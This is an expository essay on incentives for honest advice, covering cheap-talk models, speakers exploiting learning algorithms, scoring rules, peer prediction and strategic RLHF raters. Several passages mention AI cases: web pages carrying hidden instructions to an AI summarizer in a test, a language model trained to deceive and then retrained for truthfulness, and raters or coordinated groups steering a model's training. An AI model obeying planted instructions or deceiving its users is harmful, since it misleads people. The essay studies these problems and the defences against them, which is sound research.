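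Suppose good and bad mechanics are equally common, and a good one judges brakes correctly nine times in ten. If good mechanics report what they see and bad ones always say "replace", a mechanic who says "they're fine" must be good. If a mechanic says "replace" and turns out to be right, the customer's probability that he is good falls from 0.5 to 0.47, because a bad mechanic was more likely to say it. If he turns out to be wrong, it falls to 0.09.

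A good mechanic who sees worn brakes therefore has a reason to say they are fine. He wants the customer to believe him next time, when more may be at stake, and recommending new brakes makes him look greedy even when he is right. Morris proved that if good advisers care enough about their future influence, the only equilibrium in the first period is babbling, in which advice carries no information. His example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism, but recommends it so that policy makers will not think she is racist and discount her later advice.

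Keeping a record of past advice makes bad advisers more careful and helps a learner identify them, but it can also keep good advisers from speaking. Morris found that either the benefits or the harm can be greater. In some cases the learner would do better to promise not to hold early advice against anyone, if advisers could rely on that promise.

People give up some profit to stay believable. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), participants took part in a joint venture whose leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often gained more from investment. Leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not recommending investment when doing so might have earned them more.

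### How much a learning listener gives away

The customer in these models knows how common each kind of mechanic is and works out what each would do. Most learning software instead tries responses and repeats the ones that have worked. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, asked how much a speaker can influence a listener that learns this way.

Lin and Chen compare the speaker's payoff with U*, the most he could get if he could publicly bind himself to a rule for what he will say. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) uses a standard example. A professor writes letters for students, one third of whom are strong. A recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, so without letters she hires nobody. The professor gains 1 whenever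 she hires. If he writes honest letters, she hires only the strong students, and he averages 1/3. If he binds himself to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, the students he recommends are as likely to be strong as weak, so she is just willing to hire them all. He then averages 2/3, which is U* in this example, and she averages zero, the same as without letters.

In a single encounter the professor can't bind himself, so the recruiter would ignore his letters. With a learning recruiter he doesn't need to. Each round of Lin and Chen's game goes as follows:

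1. The listener's algorithm uses the past rounds to settle how it will respond to each possible message.
2. The speaker chooses how his message will depend on the facts. He may know the algorithm.
3. He sees the facts and sends a message.
4. The listener acts, both receive their payoffs, and the listener gets some feedback to learn from.

If the professor recommends slightly fewer than half of the weak students every year, the recruiter's algorithm will learn that hiring recommended students is worthwhile.

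How much he can gain depends on what kind of mistakes the algorithm eventually stops making. A *no-regret* learner's average payoff ends up at least about as good as that of the best fixed response to each message, such as always hiring after a recommendation. A *no-swap-regret* learner also could not have gained much by a change such as hiring every recommended student it had turned down, while leaving its other decisions unchanged.

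Lin and Chen proved that a speaker facing a no-regret learner can secure an average of at least

U* − C√(Reg/T),

where *T* is the number of rounds, Reg is the learner's total regret and *C* is a constant that depends on the game. He needs only a fixed rule and a limit on the learner's regret. Against a no-swap-regret learner he cannot average more than

U* + C′ · SReg/T,

where SReg is the total swap regret and C′ is another constant, even if he knows the algorithm and keeps changing his rule. In the long run such a learner does about as well as a rational listener who knows the speaker's rule.

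The first limit tightens more slowly because of the square root. A recruiter who is almost indifferent can turn down many recommended students without losing much, but each refusal means one fewer hire for the professor. He can protect himself by recommending fewer weak students, so that she loses more by refusing. If her regret averages 0.01 per round, his best precaution is to recommend about 38% of the weak students, which guarantees him 0.51 instead of 0.67.

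A no-swap-regret algorithm stops the professor from doing better than U*, but at U* the recruiter already gains nothing from the letters. Lin and Chen also note that this upper limit can fail when the listener has private information of its own.

### Leading a learner by its own record

A sender can get more than U* against many common no-regret algorithms. These algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total record for the message they have received. Lin and Chen's example is easier to follow as a story about a tipster.

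The tipster knows which of two horses, A or B, will win each race, and each horse wins half the time. A betting program hears his tip and can bet on A, bet on B or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 on B but only 0.01 on A, and a wrong bet on either loses 1. The tipster gains 2 if the program stays out and B wins, loses 2 if it stays out and A wins, and otherwise gets nothing. A rational bettor who knew the tipster's rule would stay out only when B was no more likely to win than A, so U* is zero.

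For the first 2,000 races, the tipster says "one" when A will win and "two" when B will win. The program learns to bet on A after "one", which earns it 10 in total, and on B after "two", which earns it 1,000. For the last 2,000 races, he swaps the two words.

After "one", B now wins every time. The program loses its next ten bets on A, which uses up the 10 it had earned. Betting on B after "one" has lost it 1,000 so far, so it doesn't bet on the remaining 990 or so of these races, and the tipster gains 2 on each. After "two", A now wins every time, but betting on B is 1,000 ahead, so the program keeps betting on B and losing until the end. The tipster has averaged almost 0.5 per race.

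The program finishes with nothing, yet it has no regret, because no fixed response to either word would have done better over the 4,000 races. It does have swap regret, because it would have won 990 if it had bet on B every time it stayed out after "one".

The customer who counted true statements made a similar mistake, since both relied on a total that the speaker had built up for them. Regret at least takes payoffs into account, so a lie about a gearbox counts more than a lie about a bulb. But these guarantees apply to averages over many rounds whose payoffs stay within fixed limits. They don't help with 19 visits when one visit is worth more than all the others together.

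### When the speaker is a learning algorithm

So far only the listener has learned by trial and error. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied an algorithm that learns what to say. They have in mind services such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts and then sees what the hosts charge.

Suppose an app replaces the mechanic. It sees what share of a customer's braking system needs work, in steps of 0.05 from 0 to 1, and sends one of 21 messages, none of which means anything at first. It keeps a score for each combination of share and message, and after each use it updates that score by

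new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff received.

The learning rate α was 0.05 in the simulations. The app mostly sends whichever message has the highest score for the share it sees, but occasionally picks one at random. This method is a simple form of *Q-learning*. The customers always know how the app currently uses its messages and respond as well as possible, so they don't have to learn.

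If the app earns most when customers replace exactly what they need, babbling does not last. Suppose the app happens to send message 7 slightly more often when the share is 0.9. Customers then replace slightly more after message 7, which raises the app's score when the share is high and lowers it when the share is low. The app therefore sends message 7 more often when the share is high and less often when it is low, and the message gradually comes to mean that the share is high.

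Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 states, every stable outcome in this case achieves at least 98% of the players' payoff gain from full disclosure. This share rises towards 100% as the steps between states get finer. The worst stable language identifies the three middle states exactly and, moving outwards on each side, groups the others into sets of two, three and four. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the share achieved ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%.

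The simulations in that set-up never ended in full disclosure, even when they started from it. The app's random messages are part of the reason. A customer who hears the message for 0.9 knows that the app may have sent it by accident, so she replaces slightly less than 0.9. The app then does better by exaggerating, and the highest states end up sharing a message. When the researchers reduced the randomness very slowly, the app nearly always reached full disclosure.

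Suppose the app also earns something from extra repairs, giving it a bias like the mechanic's. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that the range will divide into a few intervals. Calvano and colleagues proved that once the algorithm's bias exceeds half a step, or 0.025 here, none of these equilibria is stable for it, so it never settles on a fixed way of speaking.

They then simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The app came to use the same message, or the same few messages, for all the highest shares. It used a nearly separate message for each lower share, but it kept finding that sending the message for a slightly higher share got a better result. As it did this, those messages came to indicate lower shares, and the lowest message fell out of use. Customers treated the unused message as uninformative and replaced about half of the system. That gave the app a reason to send it for shares near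 the middle, and the cycle continued. The researchers call this an "escalator".

These cycles gave both the app and its customers higher payoffs than the best equilibrium of the static game. The app always tries to inflate its claims, but it does so slowly, so customers who know its current habits can still work out most of what it has seen. A more calculating speaker would exploit those customers until they could no longer tell from its claims what it had seen.

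The result therefore depends heavily on customers adapting as fast as the algorithm. The researchers expect talk to be less informative if customers adapt more slowly, and think the cycles might even collapse into babbling, but they have not tested this. Their evidence that the cycles are informative comes from simulations, so it is weaker than their proof that nothing is stable.

### When both sides learn

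In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated a similar game in which the listener also learns by trial and error. They used six states and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. All of the simulations converged, typically in under a million rounds, and most reached an equilibrium. The speaker revealed less as its bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pair reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, only babbling was left.

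The two studies disagree about whether learning settles. One likely reason is that Condorelli and Furlan's players both gradually stop experimenting, which can keep their habits from changing further, while Calvano and colleagues' speaker never stops experimenting and its listener responds at once to every change. More experimentation can help or hurt. It brought Condorelli and Furlan's pairs closer to the best equilibrium, but in Calvano and colleagues' simulations with a biased speaker, prolonging it eventually made the speaker worse off.

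Both studies correct an earlier impression that algorithms need shared interests to learn to communicate. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries that each valued differently. Self-interested agents that could exchange only arbitrary symbols achieved 75% of the best joint payoff, no better than the 77% they achieved without communicating. Agents that shared their rewards achieved 99% with symbols and 95% without. Cao and colleagues suspected that the selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner for misleading them. Condorelli and Furlan's agents remembered only their scores from earlier rounds, yet they learned to communicate, so punishment can't be necessary in every game.

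A listener's best protection may be what it can see for itself. Sreenivas and Larson simulated a receiver that collected apples on a grid while a sender, which could see the whole grid, recommended moves. The sender committed in advance to how often it would recommend the best move for the receiver instead of the best move for itself. In some versions, it could also take a share of the receiver's reward in return for its advice. The table gives average rewards when the receiver was rewarded only for apples and the sender was rewarded equally for apples and diamonds.

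| What the receiver can see | Receiver without advice | Free advice (receiver / sender) | Paid advice (receiver / sender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% of the grid | −20.8 | 33.2 / 49.5 | 5.5 / 69.3 |
| About 50% of the grid | 11.7 | 46.6 / 32.2 | 20.8 / 56.7 |

The receiver gained from advice in every case. But when the receiver could see little, the sender mostly recommended moves that suited itself, and when the sender could charge for advice, it kept most of what the advice was worth. A receiver that saw half of the grid could do more on its own, so the sender had to offer it better terms. These results are more favourable to communication than they would be under cheap talk, because the sender could commit itself in advance.

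### From algorithms to people

Lin and Chen's upper limit applies to human speakers as well as software, because their proof holds however the speaker chooses his messages. Their tipster's trick is harder for a person to copy, because it takes thousands of rounds, a good idea of how the learner works and a switch at the right moment. A company that deals with the same learner every day, or a coordinated group that supplies a model's training feedback, could manage it more easily than a single customer or mechanic.

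The simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Condorelli and Furlan show how algorithms behave as speakers, but they are much weaker evidence about people. A mechanic can learn that exaggeration is profitable from far fewer than a million customers, and he can predict what a customer will think before trying anything. He may also dislike lying. Condorelli and Furlan point out that their learners fit the laboratory data poorly, because people reveal more than even the most informative equilibrium predicts, as Cai and Wang's students did. Calvano and colleagues are considering experiments on whether people notice and adapt to an algorithm's shifting language. People would be the listeners in those experiments, so the results would not show how people learn to mislead.

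## Designing rewards under which the truth pays

A customer can still misjudge her mechanic's motives after years of estimating them. She can also try to change them by paying him in a way that makes the truth his most profitable answer, as the contract that paid him only when she bought the better brand of pads did. But a mechanic is often unsure himself, and she can't tell how unsure he is from a recommendation alone.

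### Paying for a probability

Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 70% chance that a customer's brake pads are worn. He tells her a probability, and a second garage then measures the pads. She pays him 100 minus 100 times the distance between his number and the result, counting worn pads as 1 and sound pads as 0. Although this rule pays him more the closer he comes, he does best by saying 100%, which earns him 70 on average. An honest 70% would earn him only 58.

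A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays for a reported probability according to what then happens. The quadratic rule squares the distance. If he reports *r* and the result is *x*, he earns

100 · [1 − (x − r)²].

If he believes the probability is *p*, he expects the squared distance to be

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on his report, and it is zero only when r = p, so he does best by reporting the probability he believes.

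| What he reports when he believes 0.7 | Expected pay, plain distance | Expected pay, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 70 |

A rule that seems to reward accuracy can easily reward exaggeration instead. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a platform that gives a worker a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the result, which is either 0 or 1, a weight of 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A worker who believes the probability of a 1 is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 0.6, but 0.6 for reporting 0.8 or more.

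The quadratic rule also gives the mechanic a reason to check the pads. If he has no idea, he says 0.5 and earns 75. If he checks and becomes certain, he earns 100, so he will check whenever that costs him less than 25. Other rules have the same properties, including the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. Experimenters use such rules to measure what people privately believe.

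### What a scoring rule needs

Someone has to check the result, and the decision to check must not depend on the report. Suppose the customer has the pads measured, and pays the mechanic, only when he reports more than 0.3, because that is when she replaces them. A mechanic who believes 0.2 then earns nothing by reporting 0.2 and about 83 by reporting 0.31. The customer could avoid this by checking one visit in ten at random and paying ten times as much for the visits she checks.

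The payment also has to outweigh whatever he gains by misleading her. The rule punishes small exaggerations very lightly, since overstating by 0.1 costs him only 1 out of 100. Suppose his expected profit from repairs rises steadily with his report, by 60 as it goes from 0 to 1. If the rule pays up to *K*, his best report is

r = p + 60/(2K),

as long as that is below 1. With *K* at 100, he overstates by 0.3. To hold him to 0.03, she would have to raise *K* to 1,000, and he would then earn at least 750 on average for advice about brakes that cost 300 to replace. She could subtract a fixed fee of 750, but then he would owe her 750 whenever he was certain and wrong, and few mechanics would accept that. If she knows what he gains from repairs, it is cheaper to pay less and subtract the exaggeration herself, as the customers did in the model of lying costs.

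Finally, the rule elicits what the mechanic believes, which may be false. The sincere mechanic who sees wear everywhere might report a 0.9 probability of worn pads for cars of which only 28% have them, and would earn about 41 on average. If he knew how often he was wrong, he could report 0.28 and earn about 80, so the rule gives him a reason to notice his mistake, though it cannot correct it.

### When nobody can check the answer

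Some answers can't be checked against a later result. A garage owner may want to know whether customers found the mechanic courteous, and only the customers know. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses one person's answer to score another's.

Suppose half of all mechanics are courteous on 90% of visits and the other half on 30%. If Ann, a customer, had a good visit, she should think there is a 75% chance that Ben, another customer of the same mechanic, had one too. If her visit was bad, she should put the chance at 37.5%. The owner asks Ann only whether her visit was good. He converts her answer into the matching forecast of what Ben will say, 0.75 or 0.375, and pays her by the quadratic rule once Ben has answered.

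If Ben is honest, Ann should be honest too, because only a true answer produces the forecast she believes. With a maximum payment of 1, after a good visit she expects to be paid 0.81 if she tells the truth and 0.67 if she lies. After a bad visit, she expects 0.77 if she tells the truth and 0.63 if she lies. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. However, the owner needs to know how common good visits are, and his customers need to agree with him on that figure.

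Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum* (2004) does not require the owner to know this. Each customer gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for her answer is

ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it. If 20% of people give an answer and they predicted 10%, it scores ln 2, or 0.69.

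This rewards honesty because people's own experiences are evidence about other people's. A customer who had a bad visit expects more bad visits than a customer who had a good one does. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than the average prediction. If many customers of the same mechanic answer honestly, the numbers in the example give these expected scores:

| Her visit | Score for saying "good" | Score for saying "bad" |
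|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.08 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.35 | 0.21 |

The reasoning requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs. As *Collective Revelation* explains, such methods treat personal opinions as independent random draws from a distribution that everyone knows. A customer who knows she is unusually hard to please doesn't fit this assumption, because she can infer little about other customers' visits from her own bad one.

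The method has worked with real respondents. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalized claims to recognize invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. The researchers could check this only because they had invented some of the items, and they would have no such test for opinions and tastes.

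### Agreeing to say nothing

Peer prediction has other equilibria besides honesty. If Ben always says "good", Ann should too, because the forecast of 0.75 is then closer. Each earns 0.94, compared with an average of 0.79 when both are honest. If both always say "bad", each earns 0.86. In both cases the owner pays more and learns nothing. Strangers who never talk may still find it easiest to agree on the truth, but customers or raters who talk to each other could discover that a fixed answer pays better.

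*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) confirms that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium under the original peer prediction method. For questions with two answers, it shows how to choose the scoring rule and slightly modify the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium.

A designer who does not know how common each experience is faces a stricter limit. If all customers swap "good" and "bad" in both their answers and their predictions, every score in the Bayesian Truth Serum stays the same. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a large class of such methods can never reward honesty strictly more than an agreed swap. The paper's own method rewards honesty as much as any swap and more than every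 other symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which everyone follows the same strategy. A swap is probably the lesser worry, because the answers still contain all the information and the owner only has to notice the reversal.

Another approach is to pay people nothing for agreeing on an uninformative report. In the markets described in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), people can still all give the same uninformative report, but everyone after the first then earns zero.

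When people answer several questions, a designer can also measure how much of their agreement would occur whatever the question. The designer scores two people by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often one person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. People who always say "good" match every time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use this idea to choose which web pages an AI system should summarize. The system drafts a summary from the other pages, splits it into separate claims, and records whether the page supports or contradicts each one. A page gets into the final summary only if its score is high enough, so its author earns visibility instead of money. If two pages take a position on every claim, their expected score is

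2π(1 − π) · η₁ · η₂,

where π is the share of claims that are true, and each η is how much more often a page supports true claims than false ones. If half the claims are true and both pages support 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, the score is 0.32. If either page ignores the facts, it is zero.

In their tests, each question came with four reliable pages, one thin page and two pages with a wrong answer, one of which also contained hidden instructions to the AI system. On one set of questions, an ordinary summary gave the right answer 25% of the time, a summary of the claims that most pages supported did so 39% of the time, and their method did so 72% of the time. On another set, the figures were 16%, 38% and 77%. They then added four pages that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority rewarded the new pages and ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful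 ones, while their method gave the new pages scores near zero.

Those four pages were easy to catch because they said the same thing about everything. The theory assumes that errors on different pages are independent. Four pages that copied one false story would agree on some claims and not on others, just as pages based on good information do, and the formula would reward them. A language model wrote the pages in the main tests, so the results show that the filter works but not that it would make human authors more honest.

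Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models' answers. They reward an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict what other models will answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then trained it again with this reward. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model was about sixty times smaller. Their guarantee covers a single participant who deviates from honesty, and they leave collusion largely to future work.

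### People whose judgments train a model

Developers of language models rely on a great many answers that nobody can check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a *reward model* to the choices of *raters*, the people who compare a model's answers. It gives each answer a score *r* such that raters choose A over B with probability

exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

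The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Raters may have no stake in the result. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT in 2022 wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater in that position does best to work out what the researchers want. But if a developer wants a model that suits a whole population and asks people for their own views, those people may care how it turns out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of them may have no settled preference to report. Others will know what they want and can try to get more of it.

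Suppose three raters are deciding how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer averages their honest reports, the result is 0.43. The third rater can report 1.0 instead, which raises the average to 0.57, closer to their preferred 0.6.

If the developer takes the median, honest reports give 0.5. If the third rater reports 1.0, the median is still 0.5. The third rater can change it only by reporting less than 0.5, which moves it further from what they want. Similarly, the first rater can change it only by reporting more than 0.5, which moves it further from what they want. The second rater already has what they want, so nobody gains by misreporting. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that taking the median prevents anyone from gaining by misreporting when any number of people choose a point on a line, provided that each has one favourite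 point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far away the other reports are. If each rater's loss is the squared distance from what they want, the total loss is 0.087 with an honest average and 0.1 with the median. But averaging gives raters a reason to exaggerate. The first rater can answer the third's exaggeration by reporting 0, which brings the average to 0.5, and no rater can then do better by changing their report. The developer ends up at the median anyway, with two of the three reports false.

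Whether honesty is a rater's best strategy under the median also depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that it is not if raters want the system to pick their own report. Raters then do best to report whatever they expect the others to report, and all the reports can converge on an arbitrary number. This does not contradict Moulin, whose voters care what the result is and not whose report is chosen.

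RLHF raters usually choose between answers rather than state a number, but they can still exaggerate. A rater who slightly prefers answer A to answer B might honestly choose A in 60% of similar comparisons. Choosing A in 69% of them doubles the inferred difference between the two answers' scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, standard RLHF, which pools everyone's choices without recording who made them, in effect averages raters' reports. Almost any rater can then gain by exaggerating, and can always gain more by exaggerating further, so they have no best report.

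### What one rater can do

A procedure is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two recent methods for learning from raters who disagree are not strategyproof.

In one of their examples, one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A method that maximizes the raters' total satisfaction picks A, which gives the first rater 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them. The method then picks B, which gives them 0.75.

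They also prove that a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose ten raters each give clarity a weight of 1, and an eleventh gives the same weight to praise for a certain company. No rater can report a weight above 10. Answer A scores 0.990 for clarity. Answer B scores 0 for clarity, 0.1 for praise, and 0.995 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, the method picks A, which is worth 9.9 in total. If the eleventh rater instead claims to give bullet points a weight of 10, B seems to be worth 9.95 and the method picks it, although it is really worth 0.1.

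This example depends on the ten honest raters having preferences so weak that their combined weight is no more than the maximum one rater can report. If that maximum were 2, the eleventh rater could not overturn the choice of A. A developer can therefore limit the damage by capping how much any one rater's feedback counts, though a cap also reduces the influence of people who honestly care a great deal.

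### Why strategyproof methods perform badly

Making a method strategyproof can also greatly reduce the raters' total satisfaction with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most about 1/*k* of the best possible total.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. It states that if voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, every strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects the favourite of one particular voter.

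Any election can be rewritten as a training problem in which each candidate is a possible answer and each voter is a rater. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater or consider only two answers. If it follows one rater, that rater's favourite may be worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to them and 1 to each of the others. The method then picks an answer worth 1 in total over one worth almost *k*, where *k* is the number of raters. If it considers only two answers, both may be nearly worthless to everybody.

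Choosing the dictator by lottery does not help. Each rater may have a different favourite that nobody else likes, while all of them share a second choice that they like almost as much. Whichever rater is chosen will then pick their own favourite over the answer that would suit everyone.

### A median for many features

The limit applies when raters can have any preferences at all. The median escaped it by assuming that they want points on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to answers with many features in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), which works in four steps:

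1. It estimates from each rater's choices how much weight they give each feature.
2. It works out a range of weights that would also fit those choices reasonably well.
3. It takes the median weight across raters, one feature at a time, for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. It picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is the main reason raters can't gain by lying. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the model should be as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cold as possible. Raters in effect vote on each feature separately, so someone who likes warmth can't get more of it by voting against it or by exaggerating. In the earlier example, the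 rater who cared about detail gained by pretending to dislike warmth only because the two answers forced a choice between detail and warmth. Real answers often force such choices, for example between detail and brevity.

If the developer could see the reported weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. It has to estimate them, and an error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. With high probability, the gain is at most a constant times

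κ√(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is how many comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave some possible behaviours poorly tested. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The average satisfaction that the method loses, compared with the best behaviour, is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

again leaving out constants, logarithms and a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The second term grows with the number of raters, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep it the same.

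The proof that the first term shrinks as raters join relies on their median weight approaching their average weight. This happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. If 60% of raters want slightly less humour and 40% want much more, the average weight on humour may be positive, but the median stays negative however many raters there are. The method would then keep favouring the 60%, and the loss would not shrink to zero.

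### Paying raters and weighting them

Many raters just want to finish quickly and don't want to steer the model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied a bonus for raters who do well on hidden questions with known answers. A rater who knows about the test will put in only enough effort to pass. If effort were fixed, mistakes about who deserves the bonus would fall exponentially as test questions were added. When raters adjust their effort to the test, the company's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where *n* is the number of test questions. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore cuts this loss by slightly more than half.

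Their experiment with 90 raters compared test questions that were ordinary comparisons with an obvious answer to ones that contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. The ordinary comparisons better separated careful raters from careless ones, probably because raters could not recognize them as tests. This shows that good test questions identify careful raters, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful.

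*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a similar check for ordinary users, who have not been hired or vetted. The method shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. Neither check would stop a rater who wants to promote a company, because the rater could answer every obvious question correctly and misreport only when the company came up.

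A developer can instead weight raters by their accuracy, if the truth eventually comes out. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper has in mind navigation apps such as Waze, whose users report on traffic that road sensors later confirm. After each round, their method multiplies a worker's weight by

1 − α · (average squared error),

where α is a small number that sets how fast weights change. This is the quadratic scoring rule with influence in place of money, so a worker who wants as much weight as possible should report what they believe.

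Two popular alternatives lack this property. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement reward workers for siding with the majority. A method called Hedge also uses squared error, but it multiplies the weight by e^(−η · error), where η has the same role as α, and this change rewards exaggeration. With η at 1, a worker who puts the probability at 0.8 maximizes their expected weight after one round by reporting 0.90.

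Hao and Duan prove that their method's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(*T* ln *N* / 2), for *N* workers and *T* rounds. With five workers, this limit averages 0.27 per round over 100 rounds, which guarantees almost nothing, since always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. The limit falls to 0.027 per round over 10,000 rounds, but 10,000 weekly rounds would take almost two centuries. These limits describe the worst case. In Hao and Duan's experiments, the method came to rely mostly on the most accurate worker.

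The proof of truthfulness assumes that workers care only about their weight. With five workers and 100 rounds, α is 0.12, so someone who overstates every answer by 0.3 in one round expects to lose only about 1% of their later weight. A shop owner who wants the app to send drivers past the door on one busy Saturday would gladly accept that loss. They could report accurately for months beforehand, like the mechanic who told the truth about bulbs.

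Charging raters for their influence deals with this motive directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose the developer uses the average of what raters report, and the raters who wanted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 each lose 1,000 times the squared distance between that average and what they want. Without the third rater, the average would be 0.35. Including that rater raises it to about 0.43, so the third rater pays for the combined loss this change causes the other two.

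| What the third rater reports | Average | Their own loss | Their payment | Total cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the truth) | 0.43 | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 1 | 94 | 95 |

With these payments, raters do best by reporting truthfully, so the developer can use the average, which serves the group best. The limit of 1/*k* does not apply, because it concerns methods without payments. But the method charges raters, who normally expect the developer to pay them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes impractical in many real applications. The method also measures what people want by what they would pay for it. A company willing to pay a great deal for favourable mentions would count as a rater with a strong preference, and could buy those mentions while reporting honestly.

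## Speakers who have deceived themselves

A scoring rule can make it most profitable for a mechanic to report what he believes, but years of earning a commission on brake pads may have biased his beliefs. If he has come to see wear because finding it earns him money, he will sincerely tell a customer that her pads are worn, and he will report a high probability even when she pays him for accuracy.

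### On purpose or by bias

One view of self-deception treats it like deceiving someone else, with one person in both roles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains, this leads to two paradoxes. A mechanic who deceives a customer about her brake pads knows that they are sound, while she comes to believe that they are worn. To deceive himself in the same way, he would have to believe both that they are sound and that they are worn. He would also have to carry out a plan that can only work if he doesn't know about it.

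Some philosophers accept that self-deception is intentional and explain how it is possible by dividing the mind. Donald Davidson's division needs only a boundary that keeps conflicting beliefs and intentions apart. He argues that recognizing an unwelcome truth gives someone a reason to hide it from himself. Other philosophers describe self-deception as an act that takes place over time. In one example, an official destroys the records of her illegal behaviour and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later, the entries convince her that she is innocent.

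Alfred Mele argues that self-deception requires neither an intention nor a hidden true belief. He first gave four conditions that are together enough for it:

- The belief that the person acquires is false.
- A motive biases how the person treats the evidence.
- This biased treatment causes the belief.
- The evidence that the person has gives more support to the opposite belief.

He later added that the person must consciously think there is a significant chance of being wrong, and must mistakenly regard their reasoning as careful and properly directed. A mechanic can meet all these conditions without ever having thought the pads were sound. He may just pay more attention to a scratch than to the gauge.

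Wishes bias some beliefs but not others, and Mele explains this by how much each kind of mistake would harm the believer. If the mechanic loses nothing by wrongly finding wear but loses a sale by wrongly finding none, he will need less evidence to conclude that pads are worn. If his employer fines him for needless repairs, he should judge more accurately. Critics object that people sometimes avoid self-deception even when one mistake would harm them much more than the other, so the explanation is incomplete.

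The two accounts differ on what a learner could uncover. If Davidson is right, the mechanic still has the true belief, and his behaviour may reveal it. In another example from the encyclopedia, Ellen says she is doing well in biology but avoids looking at her test results and hurries away from her teacher. Mele replies that a mere suspicion could explain such behaviour. If he is right, even skilled questioning of the mechanic may reveal only some doubt.

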